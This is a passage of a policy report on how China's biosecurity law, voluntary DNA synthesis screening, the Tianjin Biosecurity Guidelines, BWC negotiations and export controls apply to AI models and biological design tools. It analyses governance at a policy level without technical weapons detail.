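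China might find it easier to verify customers as part of screening. ChinaTalk argues that this is harder than checking sequences, and that China already runs identity checks on most of its population. Such checks would help detect false names but would help less in judging a customer's purpose, because a dangerous buyer may have a real name and a job at a real institute.

ChinaTalk reports that Chinese researchers have raised the subject more often in recent years and have worked with IBBIS, a Swiss non-profit that offers companies free screening software. Xu and Tian (2024), of the Academy of Military Sciences, reviewed American biotechnology rules in *美国生物技术安全治理研究* and judged them a fairly complete system. They compared the American rules with China's and made recommendations for China, which indicates that specialists close to the military also see room for improvement.

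### How far the rules reach into AI

None of these instruments was written for AI, but several apply to people who use it. The table shows how each one would apply to general AI models such as chatbots, to biological design tools, and to automated laboratories, where software-controlled robots carry out experiments.

| Instrument | General AI model | Biological design tool | Automated laboratory |
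|---|---|---|---|
| Research tiers | No | The project that uses it, but probably not its developer | Yes, for biotechnology research |
| Registration of listed items | No | Only if a list included software | Yes, for listed machines and agents |
| Pathogen laboratory rules | No | No | Yes, if it handles pathogens |
| Ban on biological weapons | People who use it to help make a weapon | People who use it to help make a weapon | People who use it to help make a weapon |
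| 2023 ethics review | Some research projects | Some research projects | Some research projects |
| 2026 clinical research regulation | No | No | Only for clinical research |
| Voluntary DNA screening | No | Its designs, once a customer orders the DNA | Not if it makes its own DNA |

It is unclear whether developing a biological design tool counts as biotechnology research under the Biosecurity Law. The law's definition covers scientific work and technological development that involves "recognizing, transforming, synthesizing and using" organisms. A company that trains a model on protein data without handling organisms could argue that it does none of these. A regulator could reply that designing a protein is part of transforming an organism. The ministries could settle the question by putting such tools in one of the three tiers.

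Automated laboratories come under the Biosecurity Law much more clearly, because they have premises, equipment and a director. However, Article 49 controls who enters a high-level laboratory, and a customer who sends instructions over the internet does not enter. The laboratory would still be responsible for the experiment, but the law does not specifically require it to vet that customer as it would vet a visitor.

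Some facilities also combine steps that the rules treat separately. Nikki Teran, in an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, writes that the Zhangjiang science hub in Shanghai is bringing AI design, synthesis and testing under one roof. A facility that makes its own DNA places no outside order for a synthesis company to screen, so the safeguards would have to be inside the facility.

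### An AI-designed sequence sent to a Chinese company

Suppose a researcher at a Chinese start-up uses a design tool to create a new protein and sends its DNA sequence to a Chinese synthesis company. The researcher has not noticed that the protein resembles a dangerous toxin.

| Step | Check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The start-up assesses the risk of the project | Mandatory, if the work counts as biotechnology research |
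| Design | Someone tests the tool or filters its output for dangerous proteins | None required |
| Order | The synthesis company screens the sequence | Voluntary |
| Order | The synthesis company verifies the customer | Voluntary |
| Order | The start-up registers the purchase | Mandatory, if the item is on a control list |
| Delivery abroad | The supplier obtains an export licence | Mandatory, for controlled items |
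| Laboratory work | The laboratory follows biosecurity standards and obtains any approval it needs | Mandatory; the requirements depend on the agent |

If the order goes to a member of the consortium, its software may flag the resemblance and staff may ask the start-up about it. A company that does not screen may deliver the DNA a few days later without anyone having checked the order. The law treats both companies the same way, since neither had a duty to check.

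The start-up is better regulated than its supplier. It should have put the project in a risk tier, and it needs suitable premises. Under Article 52, laboratories working with toxins should use the rules for pathogen laboratories as a reference. But all these duties depend on the start-up knowing what it is making. Screening is valuable here because it gives a second organisation the chance to notice what the start-up is making.

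A malicious customer would not classify the project honestly or apply for approval, so the synthesis company's decision on the order might be the only check before the DNA arrived. If the company realised what the customer intended and sent the DNA anyway, it could be guilty of assisting under Article 61. A company that never screened the order would be in a stronger legal position than one that screened it and ignored the warning, which gives companies a reason not to screen.

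Screening against a database of known threats is also less reliable when AI has designed a protein to be unlike any of them. The databases therefore need regular updates, and a company may need to assess what a sequence does as well as what it resembles.

### Should controls focus on materials or on models?

There is a strong case for China's decision to put its binding rules on laboratories and materials, because a biological weapon must be physically made, whatever software helped to design it. ChinaTalk calls DNA synthesis one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge and capability, and notes that users can get around the safeguards on AI models. This applies especially to China, where many of the best models are open-weight. A synthesis company can refuse an order whether the customer used DeepSeek, an American model or a textbook.

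AI companies have their own reasons to support mandatory synthesis screening, since most of the cost would fall on other companies. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the signers of an *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, which called on legislators to cover both DNA orders and the equipment for making DNA. The companies' self-interest does not make the argument wrong, and many biosecurity specialists support it too. The cost also appears modest. ChinaTalk cites a British estimate that each pound spent on screening would avert £3.50 in losses.

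Evidence on uplift gives the argument some support. Teran reports that AI did not yet help novices much with hands-on laboratory work but gave substantial help with computational biology. If laboratory work is still the main obstacle, it makes sense to guard the laboratory. But newer models give more accurate laboratory advice, and the finding on computational biology also weakens the argument because it means AI already helps people who have the practical skills.

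Even well-enforced physical controls have limits. 王 reported that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Gronvall considers screening necessary but "only one of many tools", and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

A bigger problem for China's approach is that the Biosecurity Law applies mainly to laboratories and purchases in China, while an open-weight model released by a Chinese company is available almost everywhere. A user in a country with weak laboratory rules and a DNA supplier that does not screen orders would face none of the controls described here. China's strict laboratory rules are therefore a good reason to worry less about misuse of Chinese models inside the country, but they do little to prevent misuse abroad.

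Chinese experts have begun to discuss whether safeguards belong in the model, the design tool, DNA synthesis or the laboratory. CISS's *AI × Bio* (2026), a podcast episode that Tsinghua's centre for international security released in August 2026, covers this question with a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory and a lecturer from Beijing Foreign Studies University. China has binding rules for laboratories but only voluntary screening of DNA synthesis. Even someone who thinks controls on models are a waste of effort should want that screening to be mandatory, because the case for physical controls is strongest at the synthesis stage.

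ChinaTalk proposes that China and the United States each require screening at home and publish basic figures, such as how many orders their companies screen. Neither country would have to inspect the other or wait for a treaty. For China, the simplest route would be a regulation under the Biosecurity Law requiring every synthesis company to screen sequences, verify customers and keep records. The regulation could cover both exports and domestic orders, and would not need to mention AI.

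## The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists are ten voluntary principles that Chinese, American and other scientists completed in July 2021. They depend on scientists' willingness to police themselves, whereas China's laboratory rules work through approvals, inspections and penalties. Universities, companies, academies and governments are meant to take elements from the principles when writing or revising their own codes. China has spent five years asking BWC members to endorse the text, so far without success.

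### From a Chinese proposal to a joint text

BWC members supported codes of conduct before China took up the idea. They hold review conferences about every five years, and at the 2006 conference they agreed that such codes help to raise awareness. At the Eighth Review Conference, in November 2016, China and Pakistan proposed a "Model Code of Conduct for Biological Scientists" that experts at Tianjin University had drafted. The conference encouraged voluntary codes in general terms, according to *The vital importance of a web of prevention*.

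China and Pakistan submitted a follow-up paper in 2018. That June, the Chinese Foreign Ministry, Tianjin University and the BWC's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, held an international workshop in Tianjin. Wang, Song and Zhang, all of Tianjin University, write in *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (2021) that Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a former chair of the treaty's annual meetings, suggested at the workshop that the proposal be named after the city.

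The proposal was purely Chinese and Pakistani until January 2021, when Tianjin University began rewriting it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre, and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering. IAP's coordinator, Peter McGrath, played a key part in the drafting, according to IAP's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. More than 20 scientists from 16 countries discussed drafts at two online workshops, on 8 April and 26 May. IAP endorsed the final version on 7 July.

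Other accounts give different numbers of countries. *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's project page, gives 15, and Chinese diplomats later gave 21. The higher figure may include the countries of scientists who commented outside the workshops.

The US and Chinese governments both helped, although relations between them were poor at the time. The US State Department supported the Johns Hopkins project, and the organisers stayed in close contact with the department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry. In *China proposes global code of conduct on biosecurity*, a South China Morning Post report, Wang described the launch in the context of the dispute over the origins of Covid-19. *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines* (Bugos, 2021) notes that in April 2021 the State Department reported "compliance concerns" about toxin research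 at Chinese military medical institutions.

When China presented the guidelines to BWC members that September, the State Department called IAP's endorsement "an excellent first step" but did not comment on China's presentation. At that stage, the department seems to have been more comfortable with a document written by scientists than with a Chinese diplomatic initiative.

China and Pakistan have declared that they "fully subscribe" to the guidelines, so the text is fair evidence of what China accepts. It is weaker evidence of what Chinese officials would have written by themselves, because Americans and others helped draft it.

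### The ten principles

China's ambassador to the United Nations sent the full text of the guidelines to the General Assembly on the government's instructions (Zhang, 2021, *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*). The table summarises the text.

| Principle | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ethical standards | Scientists | Respect human life and social ethics, use biology for peaceful purposes, and guard against malicious use, including harm to the environment |
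| 2. Laws and norms | Scientists and their professional bodies | Know and obey domestic and international rules, including the ban on biological weapons, and help to improve legislation |
| 3. Responsible conduct of research | Scientists | Prevent research misconduct, know that biology has weapons uses, and see that measures exist against misuse of products, data, expertise and equipment |
| 4. Respect for research participants | Scientists | Protect the welfare of human and non-human participants |
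| 5. Research process management | Scientists and institutions | Consider biosecurity at every stage of research; set up oversight and rules for preventing and responding to risks |
| 6. Education and training | Scientists and professional associations | Keep the profession well trained in the relevant laws and norms, with help from the social sciences and humanities, and provide regular ethics training |
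| 7. Dissemination of findings | Scientists and journals | Balance the benefits of publishing against the risk of misuse |
| 8. Public engagement | Scientists and scientific organisations | Explain benefits and risks to the public, and work together to prevent misuse of biological knowledge, tools and technologies |
| 9. Role of institutions | Research, funding and regulatory bodies | Keep expertise, equipment and facilities from harmful use; monitor and reduce risks; train scientists |
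| 10. International cooperation | Scientists and institutions | Share good practice and offer expertise when a biological threat arises |

Principles 3, 5, 7 and 9 are the most relevant to weapons. Much of the rest, such as protecting research participants, would fit in a code of conduct for almost any life science.

The guidelines give governments a small role. The introduction encourages them to use elements of the text in national practices and regulations, and principle 9 includes regulatory bodies. The ten principles contain no request that governments disclose or limit their own biodefence research, a common source of suspicion between states. The drafters could reply that the BWC already binds states and that a code for scientists has a different purpose.

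In the version of *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* that China and Pakistan (2022) resubmitted to the BWC in April 2022, a footnote defines "scientists" broadly, as practitioners whose work "includes biological science". The definition covers people who fund, teach, manage or oversee research, in companies as well as public institutes. A manager who approves a biotechnology firm's projects would therefore have the same responsibilities as its laboratory researchers.

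Most of these responsibilities are to be aware of, promote or consider something. For example, if a virologist finds a mutation that makes a virus spread more easily, the virologist and the journal should, under principle 7, weigh the benefits of publication against the danger. The Guidelines give no advice on whether to leave out the methods, whom to consult, or who decides if the author and the editor disagree.

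Unlike some other codes, the Tianjin text has no explicit advice to report a worrying project or colleague to anyone. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, an account of a Swiss initiative, compares eight codes on the misuse of biology and lists the rules they propose, which include changing a project to make it less risky, and reporting and documenting the risks. An institution could include a reporting channel in the oversight that principle 5 recommends, but the Tianjin text does not suggest this. The omission is odd, since colleagues are often best placed to notice that something is wrong.

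### Weapons, terrorism and AI in the wording

The introduction to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines warns that advances in biology could be misused, "particularly for the development and proliferation of biological weapons". The Guidelines never mention terrorism or terrorists. The closest phrases are "malicious purposes" and "deliberate misuse", which would cover an extremist, a government scientist or someone with a private grudge. The concluding paragraph focuses on intentional misuse but describes accidental harm as "equally important".

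The guidelines do not mention AI or software either. The word "data" occurs once, in principle 3's list of things that need protection from misuse. The omission is understandable for 2021, because neither the Chinese chatbots nor the state standards for them existed yet, and IAP's announcement named genome editing and synthetic biology as the technologies that made the guidelines timely.

Some of the principles still work quite well for AI. Suppose a university group trains a biological design tool on the proteins of dangerous viruses and plans to publish the weights. Under principle 5, the group should have considered misuse before it collected the data. Under principle 3, someone should protect the data. Principle 7 applies to publishing the weights, and under principle 9 the university should have a way to review the plan.

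The guidelines cover biological design tools more clearly than the Biosecurity Law does. Training such a tool surely counts as work that "includes biological science", whereas it is uncertain whether building one counts as biotechnology research under the law. But a group could follow every principle in the guidelines without testing whether its tool can design toxins, and the guidelines give no advice on which result should stop publication. It is less clear whether they cover an engineer at a chatbot company whose model has learned virology from the internet. That engineer may not be a "scientist" even under the guidelines' broad definition, and is unlikely to have heard of them.

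### Five years of seeking endorsement

Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, introduced the guidelines to BWC members in Geneva on 2 September 2021. China and Pakistan wanted the Ninth Review Conference, which Covid-19 had delayed to late 2022, to endorse the guidelines and encourage their voluntary use. They also wanted the conference to have members exchange experience of spreading the guidelines over the following years and report the results to the Tenth Review Conference.

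The proposal attracted wide support. Brazil co-sponsored the April 2022 version. Representatives of Pakistan, Brazil, Russia, the Philippines and Cuba spoke in favour at an event in Geneva on 29 November 2022, according to Tianjin University (2022), which helped to organise it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) urged members to endorse the guidelines, and the United States also advocated endorsement.

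Negotiators still dropped the proposed endorsement of the guidelines, along with several other items that had broad support, to get an agreed text, according to CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). BWC members take decisions by consensus, so a few objections can remove a proposal that most members like. CBW Events publishes daily reports by Richard Guthrie, who follows the treaty's meetings for a network of non-governmental organisations.

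The conference did create a working group to strengthen the convention, and discussion of the guidelines moved there. By October 2025 the language was more modest. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would have members "welcome" the guidelines as "one of the useful models for voluntary use", though the paragraph mentions no other model.

In December 2025, the United States could not agree to a paragraph that endorsed the Tianjin guidelines and no others, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Guthrie presented this reversal as an example of how political change at home affects a country's position at the BWC. The negotiators could probably have met the stated objection by naming a few other codes.

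The disagreement had widened by the working group's ninth session. On 17 August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence on the guidelines, as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records. Iran wanted members to "take note" of the guidelines instead of acknowledging them. China replied that earlier drafts had used "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Russia indicated that it disagreed with the United States.

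The matter was still open in early December 2026. The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December, and the Tenth Review Conference is due in 2027. Members had agreed, formally or informally, on about 93.5% of the draft report after the August session, but each part is provisional until they accept the whole. An unrelated dispute over sanctions or verification could therefore undo a compromise on the guidelines.

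The choice of verb has little practical importance. Even "endorse" would have left the guidelines voluntary, and the 2025 draft separately recommends that states encourage codes of conduct and ethics education. China has a diplomatic interest in the stronger word because it is publicly associated with the initiative, and the United States may resist the word for the same reason. Asking members to report on how the guidelines had spread was more useful than the endorsement, because the reports could have shown whether anyone was using the guidelines.

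### Evidence of use

The guidelines are available in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. IAP and the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology have sent them to their members. In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) included them in its global framework on the responsible use of the life sciences and classed them as "high-level", according to China Daily's *WHO deems Tianjin biosecurity guidelines high-level* (2022). "High-level" here means that the guidelines set out general principles rather than detailed procedures. It is not a rating of their quality.

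According to Tianjin University, McGrath told the 2022 event in Geneva that more than 150 national institutions supported the guidelines. IAP has more than 140 member academies, and its steering committee had endorsed the text on their behalf, so the figure may mostly reflect IAP's membership rather than 150 separate decisions to adopt the guidelines.

There is very little evidence that the guidelines have changed what scientists do. The sponsors have published the number of countries, academies and translations involved, but not how many universities changed their codes, how many scientists took a course based on the guidelines, or any before-and-after survey of laboratory staff. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), calls the guidelines a "consensus of international scientific community" and cites the WHO framework, but it gives no figures on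 their use in Chinese laboratories either.

It is hard to tell what effect the guidelines have had, partly because the principles are so general. A university that already runs an ethics course could claim to follow principle 6 without changing anything, and one that wrote a strict new code might never mention Tianjin. Researchers could still learn something useful, without the BWC's approval, by collecting the codes of a few hundred institutions in China and elsewhere and checking which had added provisions on weapons or publication since 2021. They could also survey laboratory staff to find out whether they know whom to tell about a worrying experiment.

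### The precedent in chemistry

Supporters of the Tianjin guidelines often point to The Hague Ethical Guidelines, a similar text for chemists that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) commissioned in 2015. A 2022 article on the InterAcademy Partnership's website argued that the BWC should endorse the Tianjin text. According to the article, professional associations adopted the Hague guidelines and included them in chemists' training. The Hague guidelines now give new chemists a starting point for their own codes and a common language across countries.

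According to the article, this success was partly due to the OPCW's support, and the Tianjin Guidelines need the same from the BWC. The argument is sensible, but the OPCW is a permanent organisation with inspectors and regular contact with the chemical industry, while the BWC has a small support unit and a working group whose mandate is about to expire. Endorsement by BWC members would give the guidelines some prestige, but it would not provide an organisation able to promote them for years.

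The working group's 2025 draft includes an international network for education in biological security, with free teaching materials and exchanges of students and staff, that could partly fill this gap. The network could teach the guidelines regardless of which verb the diplomats chose, but it depends on the same consensus.

The article also gives limited evidence of success. It shows that chemists' associations adopted and taught the text, which is more than anyone has shown for the Tianjin guidelines, but not that fewer chemists helped with weapons. Such an effect would be extremely hard to measure because so few chemists ever do.

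### What can a voluntary code achieve?

Wang and colleagues make the main argument for involving scientists, which is that state law enforcement is no longer enough as biotechnology becomes cheaper and more widespread. They write that scientists therefore need to help prevent misuse throughout their careers, starting at university. Scientists can see dangers in a project that a police officer or ministry official would miss, and can see them earlier, when the experiment is still easy to change.

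A code of conduct can help most with people who mean well but have not thought about misuse. A graduate student may publish a dangerous method because nobody has raised the subject. For that student, an hour of training could do more good than a criminal penalty. Shared principles also help when laboratories in different countries work together, since each can expect the other to have considered roughly the same risks.

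One objection to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines is that someone who wants to make a weapon will ignore them. The text does not penalise violators with the loss of a job, grant or licence. Defenders can answer that a malicious scientist usually has colleagues, who are more likely to notice if they are well trained. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on the colleagues knowing where to report their concerns, which the ten principles do not cover.

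The argument about cheaper biotechnology also has a weakness. If more people can do biology outside universities and companies, professional codes will reach a smaller share of those who could cause harm, because an amateur who learns from a chatbot has no research institution, professional association or regular ethics training. Wang and colleagues are right that law enforcement alone would then be insufficient, but a code for professionals would also be less effective.

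Self-regulation has some historical support. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, led to guidelines on genetic engineering, then a new field. According to *Pathogen Security*, the guidelines were flexible enough for scientists to update as judgments of risk changed, and by acting early the profession avoided restrictive legislation. But the guidelines, which scientists helped write, forbade certain experiments and applied to every institution that received federal money for such work, which gave institutions a financial reason to comply. The Tianjin text contains no such prohibitions and is not tied to research funding.

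The easiest way to give the guidelines some force would be a funding condition. Chinese research funders, which already pay for work on dual-use biotechnology, could require grant applicants to show how they had applied principles 5 and 7. A university that ignored the requirement would lose funding, but the guidelines could stay voluntary for everyone else. The applications would also provide the missing evidence of how the principles are applied.

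The guidelines are also valuable as a joint American and Chinese product. In recent years, both foreign ministries have helped with very few documents on weapons of mass destruction. The scientific relationship has so far outlasted the governments' agreement. On 18 August 2026, the day after American diplomats tried to delete the sentence, Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins were due to speak on the same panel in Geneva, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The panel was about mirror biology, the possible creation of organisms from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

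This cooperation is valuable, but it does not show that the code works. Scientists from rival countries can agree on general principles more easily than on rules that would expose a particular laboratory to scrutiny. China supports a verification system for the BWC, so it is not promoting a voluntary code simply to avoid stronger measures.

### Using the Guidelines as a model for AI

The clearest proposal to connect the guidelines with AI comes from an unofficial dialogue among experts from China, the United States and about a dozen other countries. INHR, which has a base in Geneva, and CNAS host the dialogue. In May 2024 it set up a working group on AI and biology, which met throughout 2025 in Geneva, Shanghai and online. The result was INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, a list of 20 measures.

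The fourth recommendation is that governments involve AI and biotechnology companies in planning future rules, including codes of conduct for highly capable general models and biological models. A footnote calls the Tianjin Guidelines "a useful example and precedent" for preventing misuse without blocking beneficial research. The experts treated the Guidelines as a model for new codes that others would write, and did not propose adding AI to the ten principles.

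Fifteen organisations endorsed the recommendations, including the centres at both universities that drafted the guidelines, Concordia AI, and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. No government ministry or large AI developer is among them. As a matter of policy, CNAS does not endorse documents. The endorsements are good evidence that specialists in both countries consider the guidelines relevant to AI, but they do not commit either government.

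The other recommendations cover much that the guidelines leave out. Governments should make safety evaluations of advanced models routine and consider what must happen when a test finds a dangerous ability. Developers of biological models could assess the risks before they start training. Governments should also consider limiting access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data, and should set policies for screening DNA orders. The experts evidently saw a code of conduct as part of a larger system that would include binding rules.

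The experts' description of the danger also closely resembles the one in TC260's Framework 1.0. They warned that AI could make it easier to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" biological weapons, the same four verbs in the same order, and listed national security, economic security and public health as at risk. They may have borrowed from TC260, or both texts may have drawn on an earlier one. Either way, Chinese and foreign specialists can agree fairly easily on how to describe the problem.

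A voluntary code might work better for general AI models than for biology in one respect. A few companies train the most capable models, so their signatures could cover much of the danger, whereas biology has a huge number of laboratories. But a university group can build a biological design tool on a modest budget, so a code for these tools would need to involve the universities, journals and funders that the Tianjin Guidelines already address.

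It would also need to be more definite about publication. A scientist with doubts about a paper can sometimes publish the main finding and leave out the method, but a developer who publishes a design tool's weights cannot so easily hold back a dangerous ability. The phrase "strike a balance" in principle 7 is poor guidance for deciding whether to publish those weights.

The people who could write such a code already meet. On 20 August 2026, the programme in Geneva included a briefing for BWC members on AI and biological risk, with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Johns Hopkins. A short supplement to the guidelines could recommend that anyone who builds a biological design tool test it for dangerous uses before publication, have someone outside the project review the results, and keep the weights private if the reviewer finds a serious risk. Tianjin University and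 Johns Hopkins could draft it with IAP in a few months, as they did in 2021, without waiting for BWC members to agree.

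## Arms-control policy and export controls

The Tianjin Guidelines ask individual scientists to restrain themselves, whereas China's arms-control policy and export-control law cover what governments and companies may transfer to one another across borders. The policy consists mostly of statements to other states, while the export law binds every Chinese exporter and carries heavy fines. Officials have only begun to extend either to AI.

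### The 2025 white paper

On 27 November 2025, China's State Council Information Office set out the government's position in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. It was the first Chinese white paper on arms control since 2005, according to *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust's (2025) analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists. Rust expected the white paper to disappoint readers who wanted to know more about China's nuclear arsenal.

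The white paper treats weapons of mass destruction mainly as a problem between states. It blames "a certain country", plainly the United States, for leaving arms-control agreements and seeking "absolute strategic superiority". The part on nuclear proliferation covers Iran, the Korean Peninsula and the plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, which China considers a breach of the spirit of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nuclear terrorism comes up only briefly, in a passage on the safety of civilian nuclear facilities and materials.

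The biosecurity section, which does not mention AI, warns that new biotechnologies face greater risks of "misuse and abuse". China opposes the spread of biological weapons, their means of delivery and related technologies, and promises to combat bioterrorism. The section also lists the bodies that carry out the BWC in China: the ministries of foreign affairs, defence, science, public security and agriculture, the National Health Commission and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Foreign Ministry is the contact point for other countries. The list does not name the internet regulator, though it ends with "other institutions" and so may be incomplete.

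In one sentence of the chemical section, China's State Council Information Office mentions AI and other new technologies alongside worries about the security of dual-use chemicals, and calls these problems "increasingly prominent". The English may mean that AI is making dual-use chemicals more dangerous, or it may list two separate worries.

The first reading is more likely, because the same section mentions an international workshop on AI and chemical safety and security that China hosted with the OPCW, the chemical weapons treaty's inspectorate. The workshop appears in a list of training courses and symposiums, and the government reports no findings or commitments from it. It was still a sensible place to start, because OPCW inspectors visit factories and check chemicals, and they can't inspect a new toxic compound that an AI model suggests until somebody makes it.

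### Does the white paper mention any other AI weapons risk?

*AI Safety in China* concluded that the white paper was apparently the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight the risk from AI and dual-use chemicals. It also found that the white paper did not address any other misuse of AI for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. The full English text supports this second finding, as the nuclear, missile, biosecurity and cybersecurity sections do not mention AI.

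Two more general passages in the white paper could fairly be read as covering AI, which it elsewhere counts among the emerging fields. The chapter on non-proliferation warns that scientific and technological progress has complicated the risk of "non-State actors acquiring WMD", and later says that China takes seriously the "proliferation risks posed by emerging science and technology". Neither passage describes how AI might help someone who wants such a weapon.

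The phrase "mitigate proliferation risks" is easy to quote out of context. It appears in a paragraph on how China manages the risks of its own military AI, between a call for quality control and one for education in military ethics. There, it most naturally refers to the risk of military AI systems spreading to others, so it is weak evidence that the government was thinking about chatbots and pathogens.

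The narrow focus on chemistry is odd, since TC260 had described AI-assisted nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons only two months earlier. AI Safety in China suggests that the government may have wanted to draw attention to its work with the OPCW, and notes that Chinese official bodies have raised biological and nuclear risks from AI elsewhere. This explanation seems right, because the BWC has no comparable organisation that could have co-hosted a workshop on AI and biology.

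Experts close to the government went further in the same month. A committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, with contributions from about 40 Chinese and foreign experts. The report proposed that countries jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive CBRN and missile-related fields, share safety tests, and agree on emergency procedures that could include halting a model's deployment. However, the conference's official summaries barely mentioned AI, so the proposal is better evidence of what advisers want than of what the leadership has accepted.

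### Verification and the dispute with the United States

China wants BWC members to negotiate a legally binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". In the white paper it also supports a dedicated global agency for biological arms control and biosecurity. This would make the BWC more like the chemical weapons treaty, which has its own agency. At present the main international tool is the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, to which China nominates experts and laboratories. The mechanism can investigate an alleged attack but cannot check whether a state is preparing one.

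Governments negotiated a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not detect violations and would expose biodefence and commercial secrets. Chinese diplomats have blamed the United States for the deadlock ever since.

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokespeople have repeatedly asked the United States to explain its work at Fort Detrick, an army research centre in Maryland, and at biological laboratories it supports abroad. In November 2022 China was the only country to join Russia in voting for a Security Council investigation into such laboratories in Ukraine. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. UN disarmament officials had already told the council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, so the vote is better evidence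 of China's diplomatic alignment than of any American violation. The biosecurity section of the 2025 white paper omits these accusations, although other sections criticise the United States freely.

The United States accuses China in turn. The State Department has concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions, and it said in its 2021 compliance report that it could not tell whether China had eliminated the biological warfare programme that American officials believe it once had. China says it has never had one, and claims in the white paper to have fulfilled its BWC obligations "fully and rigorously".

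Outsiders cannot settle either side's accusations. Research on a toxin may help develop an antidote or a weapon, and the difference can depend on quantities, plans and intentions that do not appear in published papers. The BWC lets a country take a complaint to the Security Council, but China and the United States can each veto action there. The difficulty of settling such accusations is a good argument for the protocol that China wants.

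Some scepticism about China's support for verification is still reasonable, because China risks little by supporting a protocol while the United States opposes one. The white paper does not specify which sites inspectors could enter, how much notice they would give, or whether military laboratories would be open to them. China's record under the chemical weapons treaty counts in its favour. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 OPCW inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, and China's State Council Information Office says no other member has received more. But inspecting declared chemical plants is easier than verifying compliance in biology, where a small laboratory can matter more than a large factory.

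### The American proposal for AI-assisted verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, has also supported the idea, according to AI Safety in China.

China's white paper came out two months after the speech but contains no response to the proposal. China wants verification to rest on a binding agreement that members negotiate together, and it rejects "attempts to replace the UN platform". These principles suggest that it might object to a system that Washington designed and ran, which would meet neither condition, while an AI tool that served international inspectors under a protocol could meet both.

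Some Chinese scholars might welcome such a tool. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has warned that people could use AI models with their safeguards removed to get or reconstruct dangerous biological materials. Xiao also criticised the lack of binding verification in the BWC and called for more cooperation through the UN. AI Safety in China described this as possible common ground with the United States.

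AI could plausibly make inspections more efficient by comparing what governments declare with scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images. It could flag, for example, a vaccine institute that buys far more equipment than its declared work needs. Somebody would still have to ask the institute for an explanation and perhaps visit it. That would require a treaty that permits such checks, and no BWC member has agreed to allow them. Governments would also argue about who chose the data and who could see the results.

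Since 2022, the BWC's working group has been free to consider legally binding measures, including the protocol China wants. But even if members adopt the draft report at the group's final session in December 2026, they would still have to negotiate inspection rules. The dispute over the Tianjin text suggests those negotiations could be slow.

### How export licensing works

Export control is the part of China's non-proliferation policy that binds companies directly. The main texts are the Export Control Law of 2020 and the State Council's regulations on dual-use items, which took effect in December 2024. The regulations replaced separate rules for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile-related dual-use items and came with a single control list. Weapons, nuclear materials and the most dangerous chemicals have their own regulations.

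A Chinese company that wants to sell laboratory equipment to a foreign buyer would go through roughly these steps:

1. The company checks whether the equipment is on the control list. A yearly licensing catalogue matches listed items with customs codes. It grew from about 762 entries in 2025 to 846 in 2026, according to China Briefing's *Dual Use Item and Technology Catalogue 2025vs2026 Comparison* (2026).
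2. If the equipment is not listed, the company must still apply for a licence if it knows, or should know, that the buyer might use it for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism, or in a way that endangers China's national security.
3. The company applies to the Ministry of Commerce and submits documents on the end use and the end user, meaning whoever will finally have the equipment. The buyer must promise not to change the use or pass the equipment on without permission.
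4. The ministry considers the item's sensitivity, the destination, the buyer and China's international obligations. It normally has 45 working days to decide.
5. Customs officers release the goods only after verifying the licence, as Zhongshen, a website for exporters, explains.
6. If the company later learns that the buyer has changed the use, it must stop exporting and tell the ministry.

Selling a controlled item without a licence can bring a fine of five to ten times the value of the sale. The export-control system is strong when judged by the five questions about a provision. It names the weapons, puts a duty on an identifiable company, sets technical limits for many items and includes a penalty, but it does not name any AI capability.

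The second step is the most relevant to AI. The Export Control Law covers technology, services and technical data as well as goods, so it could apply to a biological design tool that is not on any list. A Chinese company would need a licence to sell such a tool to a foreign institute that it knew worked on weapons, and would be unlikely to get one.

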